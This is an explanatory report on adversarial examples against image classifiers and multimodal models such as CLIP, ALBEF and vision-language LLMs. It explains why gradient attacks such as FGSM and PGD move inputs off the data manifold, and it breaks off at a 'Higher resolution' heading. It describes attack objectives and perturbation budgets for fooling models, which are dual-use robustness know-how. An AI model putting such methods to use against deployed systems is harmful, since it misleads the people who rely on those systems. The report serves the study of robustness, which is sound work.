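# Off-manifold adversarial examples: why attacks on multimodal models produce unrealistic or invalid inputs

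## Adversarial examples, natural data and three ways to be unrealistic

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or created to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input may be a photograph, a sentence, or a photograph with its caption. In the best-known case, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and adds noise too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives the photograph a different label. Most attacks search for any change that will fool the model, so the change need not resemble anything a camera or a writer would produce.

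Researchers disagree on whether an adversarial example has to look natural. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, noted that the literature had no consistent definition and adopted a broad one, under which any input counts if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a narrower one: a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real example. The broad definition is more useful for studying unrealistic inputs because it leaves realism open as something to measure, while the narrow one nearly rules such inputs out.

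### The attack objective and its size limit

An attacker who can see a model's internals (a "white-box" attacker) can treat the search as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. The attack leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

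$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here δ is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry for every pixel value. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change, ignoring its sign, and ε is the cap on it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this maximisation the inner step of a training method in which the model learns from the worst inputs the attack can find.

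To solve it, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step that moves every value by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent, the method Mądry and colleagues favoured, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back inside the cap after each one. The attack succeeds if the predicted label changes, and the attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which that happens. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss towards one particular wrong answer and succeeds only if the model gives that answer.

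A standard cap is 8/255. Digital images usually store the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this cap lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe it as the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker may change all of them at once.

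Other papers use different caps. *VoteAlign* (2026), which tests ways of detecting attacks on an image-text model, uses 3/255. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) allows 2/255 on the image and one replaced token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Caps are much higher for small images of letters and digits. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses 0.3 of the whole range, more than nine times 8/255. Other measures of size include the number of pixels changed and the ordinary straight-line length of δ.

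The cap is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mądry and colleagues chose it to capture perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), in a textbook-style treatment, states that the cap defines what the attacker may do and is "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Whether a given cap hides the change depends on the picture and the viewer. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote which noise levels counted as imperceptible. For this kind of cap, they accepted 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 standard.

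The objective requires only that the model give a wrong answer and that *x* + δ stay close to *x*. This doesn't guarantee that *x* + δ is realistic, because a point close to a natural image isn't necessarily a natural image.

### The manifold hypothesis

Every possible 32 × 32 colour picture can be represented as a point in a space with 3,072 axes. Almost all of these points look like static, because pixels picked at random practically never form a recognisable scene. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data lie on or very near a smooth, low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold.

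A line in a plane illustrates these terms. Each point in the plane needs two coordinates, so the ambient dimension is 2. A point that must stay on the line can vary in only one way, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Suppose the line is the horizontal axis, natural data lie on it, and we start at the natural point (3, 0). Moving to (3.5, 0) follows the line, in the tangent direction, and ends at another natural point. Moving to (3, 0.5) is perpendicular to the line, in the normal direction, and ends off the manifold. Most moves combine the two directions. A step of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 but ends 0.4 from the line, because only the normal part moves the point away from the line. If the line bends, the tangent direction changes from place to place, and a long straight step along the tangent also leaves the curve.

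Images have the same structure, but with far more directions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a set of 698 photographs of a sculpted face that are thought to differ only in camera position (two dimensions) and lighting (one dimension). Each photograph is 64 × 64 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 4,096. If the intrinsic dimension is 3, each photograph has three tangent directions, which correspond to moving the camera or the light, and 4,093 normal directions, which change the image in ways that these movements could not.

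Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of ordinary photographs, so researchers estimate it from how fast the number of neighbours around each data point grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat sheet, so faster growth means a higher dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of estimator and put ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours were counted. Each ImageNet picture has 150,528 values at the resolution they used. The estimate for CIFAR-10 was 13 to 26. To check the method, they generated dog pictures with an image generator that had only ten controls free to vary, and the estimates settled around ten.

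These figures are uncertain. On the face photographs, where the expected answer is 3, eight estimators returned values from 3.49 to 25.71. Salvatore and colleagues note that the estimator they use gives too low a figure unless the sample is enormous. For a similar reason, *3L-D* (2026), a study of photographs taken in low light, relies on comparisons between estimates rather than their absolute values. Still, even if the ImageNet estimate were ten times too low, there would be only a few hundred tangent directions and about 150,000 normal ones.

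Pope and colleagues call the hypothesis itself controversial, but defend it as at least approximately right for images because random pixels almost never make a picture and every natural image has close natural neighbours, such as the same scene slightly brighter. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, which can differ in dimension, rather than on a single one. The hypothesis fits text least well. Words are discrete, so a sentence can't be moved a hundredth of the way towards another one, and "off-manifold" has to be used more loosely to mean a string of words that people would hardly ever write.

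### Off-manifold, visibly altered, semantically invalid

"Unrealistic" can mean any of three things. An input is off-manifold if it lies away from natural data; that is a fact about geometry, and no observer comes into it. It is visibly altered if a person can tell that someone has tampered with it. It is semantically invalid if people would no longer give it the original label or meaning. (Plausibility, a looser word, is the extent to which an input passes for natural data, whether people or some stated measure do the judging.)

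The literature often conflates these. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), for example, treats imperceptibility as ensuring that the content stays the same. This is reasonable for pictures, since a person who sees no difference will give the same label. But a visible change can also preserve the content, and imperceptibility does not show whether the picture is still on the manifold.

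The faintly noisy photograph is a valid example but very probably off-manifold. Goodfellow and colleagues changed a classifier's answer on an ImageNet photograph with a perturbation about as large as the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. People can't see the change and would give the photograph the same label, so the example is valid. The evidence that such examples are off-manifold is most direct for images whose manifold is known. Stutz and colleagues constructed letter images with a known manifold and found that ordinary attacks leave it almost at a right angle. The evidence for photographs is less direct because their manifold is unknown.

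A word swap can do the opposite, leaving a sentence natural but changing its meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an attack on a film-review classifier replaced "riveting" with "baffling". That swap alone leaves good English but turns praise into complaint, so a classifier that changes its answer from positive to negative has made no mistake. (The attack also replaced "ride" with "motorbike", which does reveal the tampering.) In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 63% of a sample of the attack's texts had changed their meaning, 30% were nonsense and only 7% kept the original sense. The meanings probably changed because a language model proposed replacement words that fitted the context and grammar, and antonyms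 fit both very well.

Images can fail in the same way. Stutz and colleagues show a handwritten "5" that moves along the manifold until it becomes a natural "6", while the attacker still labels it "5". They therefore require that the original label of an on-manifold adversarial example remain the most probable one under the true data distribution.

Salvatore and colleagues show noise images that a network classifies as "cat" with high confidence. Such an image is far off the manifold, nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and it has no meaning to preserve. Image-text models accept similar inputs.

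Finally, visible tampering can leave the meaning intact. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) invited large, visible modifications that would not stop a person from recognising the content. Gilmer and colleagues give an example with a real motive. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers know the picture has been altered, but they only want to see the fight.

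Whether a change is "visible" also depends on whether the viewer can see the original. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish a change that nobody can detect even when comparing it with the original from an input that merely arouses no suspicion on its own. Only the second, weaker standard can apply to text, because, as Morris and colleagues observe, two different strings of words are never truly indistinguishable. They alter a line of Shakespeare to show what can go wrong. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is grammatical but changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but is ungrammatical. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but is suspicious, since Shakespeare never used "gonna". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, likewise score validity (whether readers still assign the original class) separately from naturalness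 (whether readers believe a human wrote the text).

Validity also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### What "unconstrained" means

The word "unconstrained" has two nearly opposite uses. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which an unconstrained attacker can change the pixels by any amount, but every human judge has to agree that the submitted picture is unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. Stutz and colleagues call an attack unconstrained if it is not required to stay on the manifold, even though they cap the size of the perturbation at 0.3.

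In Stutz and colleagues' usage, which is the helpful one for questions of realism, an unconstrained perturbation is a change chosen without any requirement of realism, whether or not its size is limited. Noise within 8/255 is therefore unconstrained, as is static generated from scratch. Brown and colleagues asked for unrestricted adversarial examples, which are inputs with no cap on pixel change that should look natural and keep their meaning. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, defines "natural" relative to the dataset the originals came from rather than by photographic quality, because many unaltered ImageNet pictures are old, badly lit and low in resolution, and would look odd to a modern viewer.

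### Three kinds of multimodal model

Multimodal models take more than one kind of input, in this report images and text. All of them begin with encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector called an embedding. They differ in how they process the embeddings.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has an image encoder and a text encoder that interact only through a shared embedding space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and computes all *N* × *N* similarities between the images and texts. Training raises the *N* similarities of true pairs and lowers the rest. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds it along with a few descriptions, such as "a photo of a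 cat", and the description whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's is chosen. Zhang and colleagues call this design an aligned model.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, which Zhang and colleagues call a fused model. Like CLIP, it has an image encoder and a text encoder and aligns their outputs in much the same way, but it then feeds both outputs into a third encoder. There, a mechanism called cross-attention lets the representation of each word use information from the relevant parts of the image. ALBEF is trained to align the embeddings, to fill in hidden words with the help of the image, and to judge whether an image and a text belong together. For the judging task, Li and colleagues chose hard mismatches, which are captions similar to the right one but wrong in detail.

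The remaining kind is language models that accept images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a common pipeline in which encoders produce an embedding for each input, a fusion step combines the embeddings, and a decoder writes the answer as text. Many large vision-language models use CLIP's image encoders, according to *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025). Jain and colleagues warn that a model inherits its encoder's weaknesses, so noise that fools the encoder on its own can cause errors in everything downstream.

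In attacks on these models, each input gets its own perturbation and its own cap, such as a brightness limit for the image and a word limit for the text. Some tasks, such as finding the right caption for a picture, have no class label to get wrong, so Zhang and colleagues maximise a distance between embeddings instead. For fused models they push the combined embedding away from its original position, and for CLIP they push the image's embedding away from the text's.

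### When the pair is unnatural

An image-text pair can also be unrealistic because the two don't match, even when each is natural on its own. For example, a photograph of a beach and the sentence "a bowl of soup on a wooden table" are both natural, but the sentence is not a natural caption for the photograph. We can represent this on the plane from earlier, with the image as the horizontal coordinate and the text as the vertical one. Every value between 0 and 1 is natural on its own, and matching pairs lie on the diagonal. The point (0.2, 0.9) has two natural coordinates but is far from the diagonal, so checking the image and the text separately would miss the mismatch.

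A mismatch between image and text is weak evidence of an attack, because real pairs can be mismatched too. Li and colleagues report that image-text pairs collected from the web tend to be noisy and only weakly related, with words that have nothing to do with the picture or text that leaves out things the picture shows. For example, someone might post a holiday photo with the words "best week of my life", which say little about what the photo shows. Conversely, captions treated as wrong for an image during training may describe it well.

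An image-text pair stays valid under attack if people would still see the original relation between image and text, whether or not the two match well. Zhang and colleagues use visual entailment, in which the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither, and they attack pairs where the picture supports the sentence. If invisible noise on the picture changes the model's answer to "contradiction", the pair is still valid and the model is wrong. Suppose the attacker instead uses the one permitted word change to turn "a man rides a horse" into "a man rides a bicycle". The sentence is still fluent and the photograph is unchanged, but the picture now contradicts the sentence, so the pair is no longer valid and "contradiction" is the correct answer.

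## Theory: why the easiest way to fool a model leads away from the data

### What chance alone gives

A perturbation can move an input far from natural data without being designed to. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If we assume that natural images near it vary in 30 independent ways, the manifold of natural images has 30 tangent directions there. A random change spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all 3,072 perpendicular directions, so about 1% (30/3,072) falls in the tangent directions. The tangent part is therefore about a tenth of the change's length, and the change leaves the manifold at an angle of about 84 degrees.

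So a mostly normal perturbation is not, by itself, evidence that attacks avoid the data. The near-right angle that Stutz and colleagues found for letter images should be compared with this baseline. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, made such a comparison for three image collections, including MNIST (small grey pictures of handwritten digits). They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Slightly changing each number in the code and rebuilding the image gives the tangent directions. They divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its tangent part. For a random direction, this ratio is about √(*D*/*d*), where *D* is the number of values per image and *d* is the number of values in the code.

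| Images | Values per image | Code length | Ratio, random direction | Ratio, attacks | Effect of the tangent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% |

The attacks leaned away from the manifold more than chance only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they leaned towards it. The last column gives the share of the change in the classifier's scores that the tangent part produces on its own. Shamir and colleagues take these small shares to mean that the networks respond mainly to the normal part. However, the tangent part also makes up only about 7%, 3% and 3% of the attack's squared length, and an attack that follows the gradient of a nearly linear function would give about the same shares of the effect.

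A further test by Shamir and colleagues fits this interpretation. An attack restricted to tangent directions had to move the input 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack, while one restricted to normal directions had to move it only 1% to 3% farther. These classifiers therefore seem about as sensitive to a change in any one normal direction as in any one tangent direction, but there are many more normal directions.

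The estimates are rough. The codes have more dimensions than most estimates of the data's intrinsic dimension, so some "tangent" directions may really be normal to the manifold. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were also on average 7.88 units from the originals, about 26 times the length of a typical perturbation, so the tangent directions are those at a point well away from the original image.

We still need to explain why training leaves a classifier sensitive to normal changes. A classifier has to react to tangent changes, because they turn one natural picture into another. But natural pictures never differ in the normal directions, so reacting to normal changes doesn't improve accuracy.

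### A linear example

Suppose an input has 3,072 coordinates, but natural data vary only in the first, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The other 3,071 coordinates are always 0. The classifier computes a score and predicts the class from its sign:

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.02\,(x_2 + x_3 + \dots + x_{3072})$$

Every natural input scores exactly +1 or −1, so the classifier makes no mistakes. The small weights have no effect on natural inputs, so no test on natural data would reveal them.

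An attacker who starts at +1 and stays on the data's line has to lower the first coordinate by 1, half the distance to the other class, to bring the score to zero. If the attacker instead lowers every coordinate by *t*, the score falls by *t* × (1 + 0.02 × 3,071), or 62.42*t*, so it reaches zero when *t* is about 0.016. That is about 0.8% of the data's range of 2, or 2/255 of the range. The first coordinate is still 0.984, so anyone who judged the input by that coordinate would keep the original label.

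The advantage is smaller when measured in Euclidean (straight-line) length. The shortest route to the boundary runs along the weight vector and has length 1/√(1 + 3,071 × 0.02²), or about 0.67. It also stays closer to the data, with 55% of its squared length in normal directions, compared with 99.97% for the attack that changes every coordinate equally.

Extra unused coordinates also affect the two measures differently. Doubling the number of coordinates to 6,144 while keeping the weights at 0.02 halves the change needed per coordinate to 0.008, but reduces the Euclidean length only to 0.54. A cap on each pixel therefore favours off-manifold attacks much more than a cap on total length does.

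### Where the unused weights come from

A weight of 0.02 is realistic because a network's first-layer weights usually start as random numbers of typical size 1/√*D*, which is 0.018 for 3,072 inputs. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that such weights can remain after training.

Their network has a hidden layer of *m* neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive (a "ReLU"). Training changes only these weights. The training data lie exactly in a flat subspace, so they have no normal part, meaning no part perpendicular to that subspace. Each training step adds multiples of training inputs to a neuron's weights, so the normal part of the weights keeps its random starting value throughout training.

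Let *g* be the number of normal directions and *a* the number of neurons active at an input *x*. With probability at least 1 − e^(−*g*/16), the normal part of the gradient of the network's output *N* satisfies

$$\|\nabla_{\perp} N(x)\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{a}{m}\cdot\frac{g}{2D}}$$

If half the neurons are active and 99% of directions are normal, this comes to about 0.5. A steep gradient at one point doesn't guarantee an error nearby, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a perturbation in a fixed normal direction. The same direction works for every input in the subspace, and only the length needed varies.

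That second theorem holds only if *g* is at least 32(*m* − 1)log(*m*²*D*). For pictures of CIFAR-10's size with 30 intrinsic dimensions, this allows about eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. The constants are also loose. If the output is 1 and a quarter of the neurons help the attack, the theorem guarantees success with a perturbation of length 45, but the picture itself has length 55 in their scaling. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the perturbations that fool real networks.

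The mechanism predicts that smaller starting weights should make a network harder to fool in normal directions. Melamed and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights reduce the normal gradient, and so does weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If each step removes 0.01% of a weight, a network with 3,072 inputs needs about 44,000 steps to reach the level their result requires. They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights moved the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) farther away in normal directions, but hardly moved it along the data.

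Real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other directions hold the remaining 5%, so training still affects the weights in those directions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) starts from this observation.

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights would stop mattering if training ran to convergence. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, further training with the usual losses keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches that of a weighted sum of training inputs. If no input has a part normal to the data manifold, neither does the sum, so the leftover weights become negligible next to the trained ones. Haldar and colleagues accept that practical training always stops early, so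 leftover weights can still have some effect, but they deny that these weights are the main cause.

In their model, the data form clusters, and an observed input is

$$\tilde{x} = Mx + \zeta + \omega$$

Here *x* is the underlying signal, with *d* coordinates, and *M* places it in the *D*-dimensional input space without changing any distances. The offset ζ is random but identical for all members of a cluster, and ω is noise in the single observation. The offset carries no information about how members of a cluster differ, but training still absorbs it into the weights, where it acts like an added constant. An attacker can change this "constant" by altering the input in the directions of the offset. Haldar and colleagues call these parts of the weights "volatile biases".

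The room real images leave for this depends on the gap *g* = *D* − *d*. Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension *d* in three ways. Local PCA counts the directions that hold most of the variation in a small neighbourhood, and the other two methods use distances between neighbours.

| Images | Ambient dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
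| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| The same at 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The methods give different answers on whether digits or CIFAR-10 pictures vary in more ways, but all the estimates are far below the ambient dimension. In the last two rows, enlarging the pictures multiplies the number of values by 25 but barely changes the estimates, so nearly all the added directions are normal to the data manifold.

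Their main theorem concerns a two-layer network that has trained to convergence. It classifies new inputs of the same kind correctly with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−*D*/16), yet a normal perturbation **z** exists that changes the answer, with

$$\|z_\perp\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{d}{c\sqrt{k g \tau^2}}\right), \qquad \|z_\perp\|_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{2\log(2g)}}{c\,g\,\tau}\right)$$

where *k* is the number of clusters, τ is the typical size of the offset per coordinate and *c* is the share of clusters in the smaller class. The assumptions keep τ² to the order of *d*/*D*. If we put in that value, the Euclidean length levels off at about √*d*/(*c*√*k*) as the gap grows, which is the same order as for a perturbation along the manifold. The largest change to any one coordinate, by contrast, shrinks towards zero, roughly as √(log *g*/*g*). As in the linear example, off-manifold attacks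 become cheap mainly when the cap applies to each pixel.

These formulas give upper limits on the perturbation needed, and they rely on strong assumptions. With two clusters, one condition holds only if *g*τ² exceeds about 2,900. Since τ² is also of the order of *d*/*D*, this suggests that the intrinsic dimension would have to be in the thousands, but the values in the table are in the tens.

The experiments therefore matter more than the constants. Haldar and colleagues ran simulations with an intrinsic dimension of 100 and found that the tangent share of an unrestricted attack fell as they raised the ambient dimension. When they added grey borders to MNIST digits, which add pixels but no information, smaller perturbations fooled the network. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. All reached 99% accuracy, but accuracy under attack was lower at higher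 resolution. This is partly because the same per-pixel limit allows a perturbation five times as long at 320 × 320 as at 64 × 64.

The two groups' experiments seem to conflict over the effect of starting weights. Haldar and colleagues tried smaller starting weights and weight decay in their simulations, but the networks remained about as vulnerable off the manifold. The results probably differ because the data do. Melamed and colleagues' data have no variation in the normal directions, so the starting weights are the only thing to remove, whereas in Haldar and colleagues' data, training puts the offsets back. Photographs vary a little in many directions, so the offsets match them more closely, although leftover starting weights may add to the vulnerability.

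If surplus dimensions were the whole cause, removing them should solve it. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite two earlier studies in which dimension reduction with PCA, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance, did not make models robust as expected. Their explanation is that gradient descent learns too slowly in directions where the data vary little. (They call high-variance directions "on-manifold" and low-variance ones "off-manifold", so in this account an off-manifold feature can carry real information.)

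Their example is a classifier for birds and insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak settles those cases, and it varies little. The best classifier would rely heavily on the beak, and only a large change could then fool it. Gradient descent, however, uses one step size for all directions. The step has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, which is wing length, and such steps make slow progress on the beak. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed in the low-variance direction grows with

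$$\left(\frac{\sigma_{\parallel}}{\sigma_{\perp}}\right)^2$$

where the two σ's are the standard deviations in the high- and low-variance directions. If wing length varies ten times as much as the other feature, that feature takes on the order of a hundred times as many steps.

When few cases overlap, wing length alone quickly makes the loss small. Training looks finished, but the boundary still runs close to the data in the neglected direction. If the classes don't overlap at all in the high-variance features, the theory predicts fast convergence and a robust classifier. The theory also explains why PCA fails. The directions PCA keeps still differ in variance, and it may discard the feature that would have separated the classes.

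To test the idea, they trained ordinary networks for 1,000 passes through the data, although the loss was near zero after about ten. Robustness to attack kept rising, and faster with an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature. With that optimiser, a network trained only on clean MNIST digits kept about 80% accuracy when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for clean training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes gave about 60% accuracy with a limit of 8/255, more than the 47% that Haldar and colleagues quote for a network trained on adversarial examples.

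These figures may overstate the networks' robustness. Very long training makes a network extremely confident, and its loss can then become so flat that projected gradient descent, the attack they used, has hardly any gradient to follow. An attack designed to avoid that problem might succeed far more often. The gains also vanished when the networks included batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales signals between layers. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to such networks learning a different kind of boundary. Slow learning plausibly contributes to the vulnerability, but these experiments don't show how much.

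### Boundaries that bend around the data

The boundary in the linear example is flat, but real classes interleave, so the boundary between them has to curve. The dimpled manifold model describes how it might do so. We can picture natural images as a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, with red and blue patches for two classes. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on data like this, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below it at the red patches and rising just above it at the blue ones, rather than forming vertical walls between the patches.

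"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. The decision boundary first moves close to the sheet of natural images ("clinging"), then slowly bends to the correct side of each patch of the sheet ("dimpling"). Shallow dimples are enough if the classifier's score changes steeply perpendicular to the sheet, so training can fit the labels without bending the boundary sharply. As a result, a short perpendicular step from any image crosses the boundary.

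This would explain why perturbations are small and look like noise. Reaching real images of the target class would take a long step along the sheet, whereas a vertical step can be short and need not resemble the target. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by only about 0.018.

The direct evidence comes from two and three dimensions, where one can draw the boundary. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could measure only the distance from test images to the boundary. The average distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, which fits the two phases. But it was already small at the start, and one can infer little about the boundary's shape from distance alone, so the dimples remain an interpretation for real networks.

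A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues seems to count against the idea that normal directions contain nothing useful. They altered each training image so that a network assigned it to a wrong class, labeled it as that class, and trained a new network on these images alone. Every label looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified many unaltered test images correctly. They concluded that the perturbations contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label in natural images but that people don't notice.

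Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric alternative. Suppose the original decision boundary runs a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamoles up by 2ε, and the labels are swapped. A new boundary that runs ε below every image now labelled "cat" and ε above every image now labelled "guacamole" ends up almost where the old one was. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary, but the choice between them still matters for realism. If the perturbations contain patterns that occur in photographs, some of what looks like meaningless noise lies along the data manifold, in directions that an autoencoder may miss.

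So far each attack has moved either along the data or away from them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, ask whether it is enough to check the two separately. They define adversarial risk as the probability that an input has an adversarial example within distance ε (inputs that the model already gets wrong count too). Normal risk counts only perturbations perpendicular to the manifold, and in-manifold risk only those that stay on it. They prove that

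$$R_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon) \;\le\; R_{\text{std}} + R_{\text{nor}}(\epsilon) + R_{\text{in}}(2\epsilon) + R_{\text{near}}(\epsilon)$$

where *R*_std is the ordinary error rate. The last term covers inputs that are safe in both respects themselves but have a neighbour on the manifold, within 2ε, that a normal perturbation can fool.

That term can account for nearly all the risk. In Zhang and colleagues' counterexample, the data fill a line segment from 0 to 1 and all have the same label. The decision boundary is far above the segment except at narrow notches, where it drops to a height of ε/2. With ε = 0.1 and 100 notches whose widths total 0.01, a perpendicular step of 0.1 reaches the boundary from only 1% of the points, and no step along the segment changes the label. Yet every point is within 0.005 of a notch, so a diagonal step shorter than 0.1 fools the classifier from every point. Testing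 the two directions separately would therefore give a risk of 1%, although the true risk is 100%.

If the normal risk is exactly zero, the extra term disappears, and ordinary errors and in-manifold risk bound the total. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training could therefore concentrate on normal perturbations. The result requires ε to be below a limit that depends on the manifold's curvature. They checked the inequality only on toy data in two and three dimensions. On a circle with ε = 0.1, the measured risk was 7.1% and the bound was 16.5%. The toy data had only one normal direction, so these tests don't cover cases where normal directions outnumber tangent ones by a hundred to one.

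### What robust training changes

None of these accounts implies that a classifier must be sensitive to changes normal to the data in order to be accurate. In the linear example, setting the 3,071 small weights to zero would leave the classifier just as accurate, and the shortest attack would then be a change of 1 along the data.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) connect this to the known fact that robust models' gradients look like recognisable parts of the image, while ordinary models' gradients look like noise. They add small random noise to an input and consider the share of the squared change in output that comes from the noise's normal part. They prove that, as the noise becomes very small, this share equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in normal directions. A model that ignores normal noise must therefore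 have a gradient that runs along the manifold. The normal share of the gradient's squared length is 55% for the linear example and would be about 99% for a gradient pointing in a random direction on CIFAR-10.

They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each class, lie along the part of the manifold relevant to the label. For a classifier of cats and dogs, that part would describe the animal, not the background. The result needs an extra assumption about class probabilities off the manifold, because natural data don't define any there.

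Common methods of robust training penalise sensitivity in all directions alike, so it is surprising that they should favour the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues' argument starts from a penalty on the squared gradient, which splits into two parts:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|\nabla_{\parallel} f\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\perp} f\|^2$$

Training can reduce the normal part first, because doing so doesn't hurt performance on natural data, whereas reducing the tangent part makes it harder to tell the classes apart. The argument is exact for linear models trained with squared error and weight decay, because their weights end up as a combination of training inputs and have no normal part. Srinivas and colleagues say they lack a rigorous explanation for deep networks.

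Measurements by Srinivas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 agree with the argument. Networks with little or no robust training reacted more to noise normal to the data manifold than to noise tangent to it. As robust training grew stronger, networks reacted steadily less to normal noise and about the same to tangent noise. Even stronger training reduced the reaction to tangent noise too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients resembled natural image structure most at an intermediate strength. Srinivas and colleagues had to estimate the manifold with an autoencoder, and they tested random noise, which is milder than an attack.

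Training on adversarial examples probably works in a similar way. Haldar and colleagues note in the dimension-gap paper that these examples surround the manifold in every direction, so the training data no longer have unused dimensions. Shamir and colleagues say this training deepens the dimples. On either view, crossing the boundary in a direction normal to the manifold takes a longer step, and more of the gradient lies tangent to the manifold. Adversarial examples for robust models should therefore look more like the target class, as earlier experiments found. How unrealistic an adversarial example looks depends on the model as well as the attack method.

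### Higher resolution

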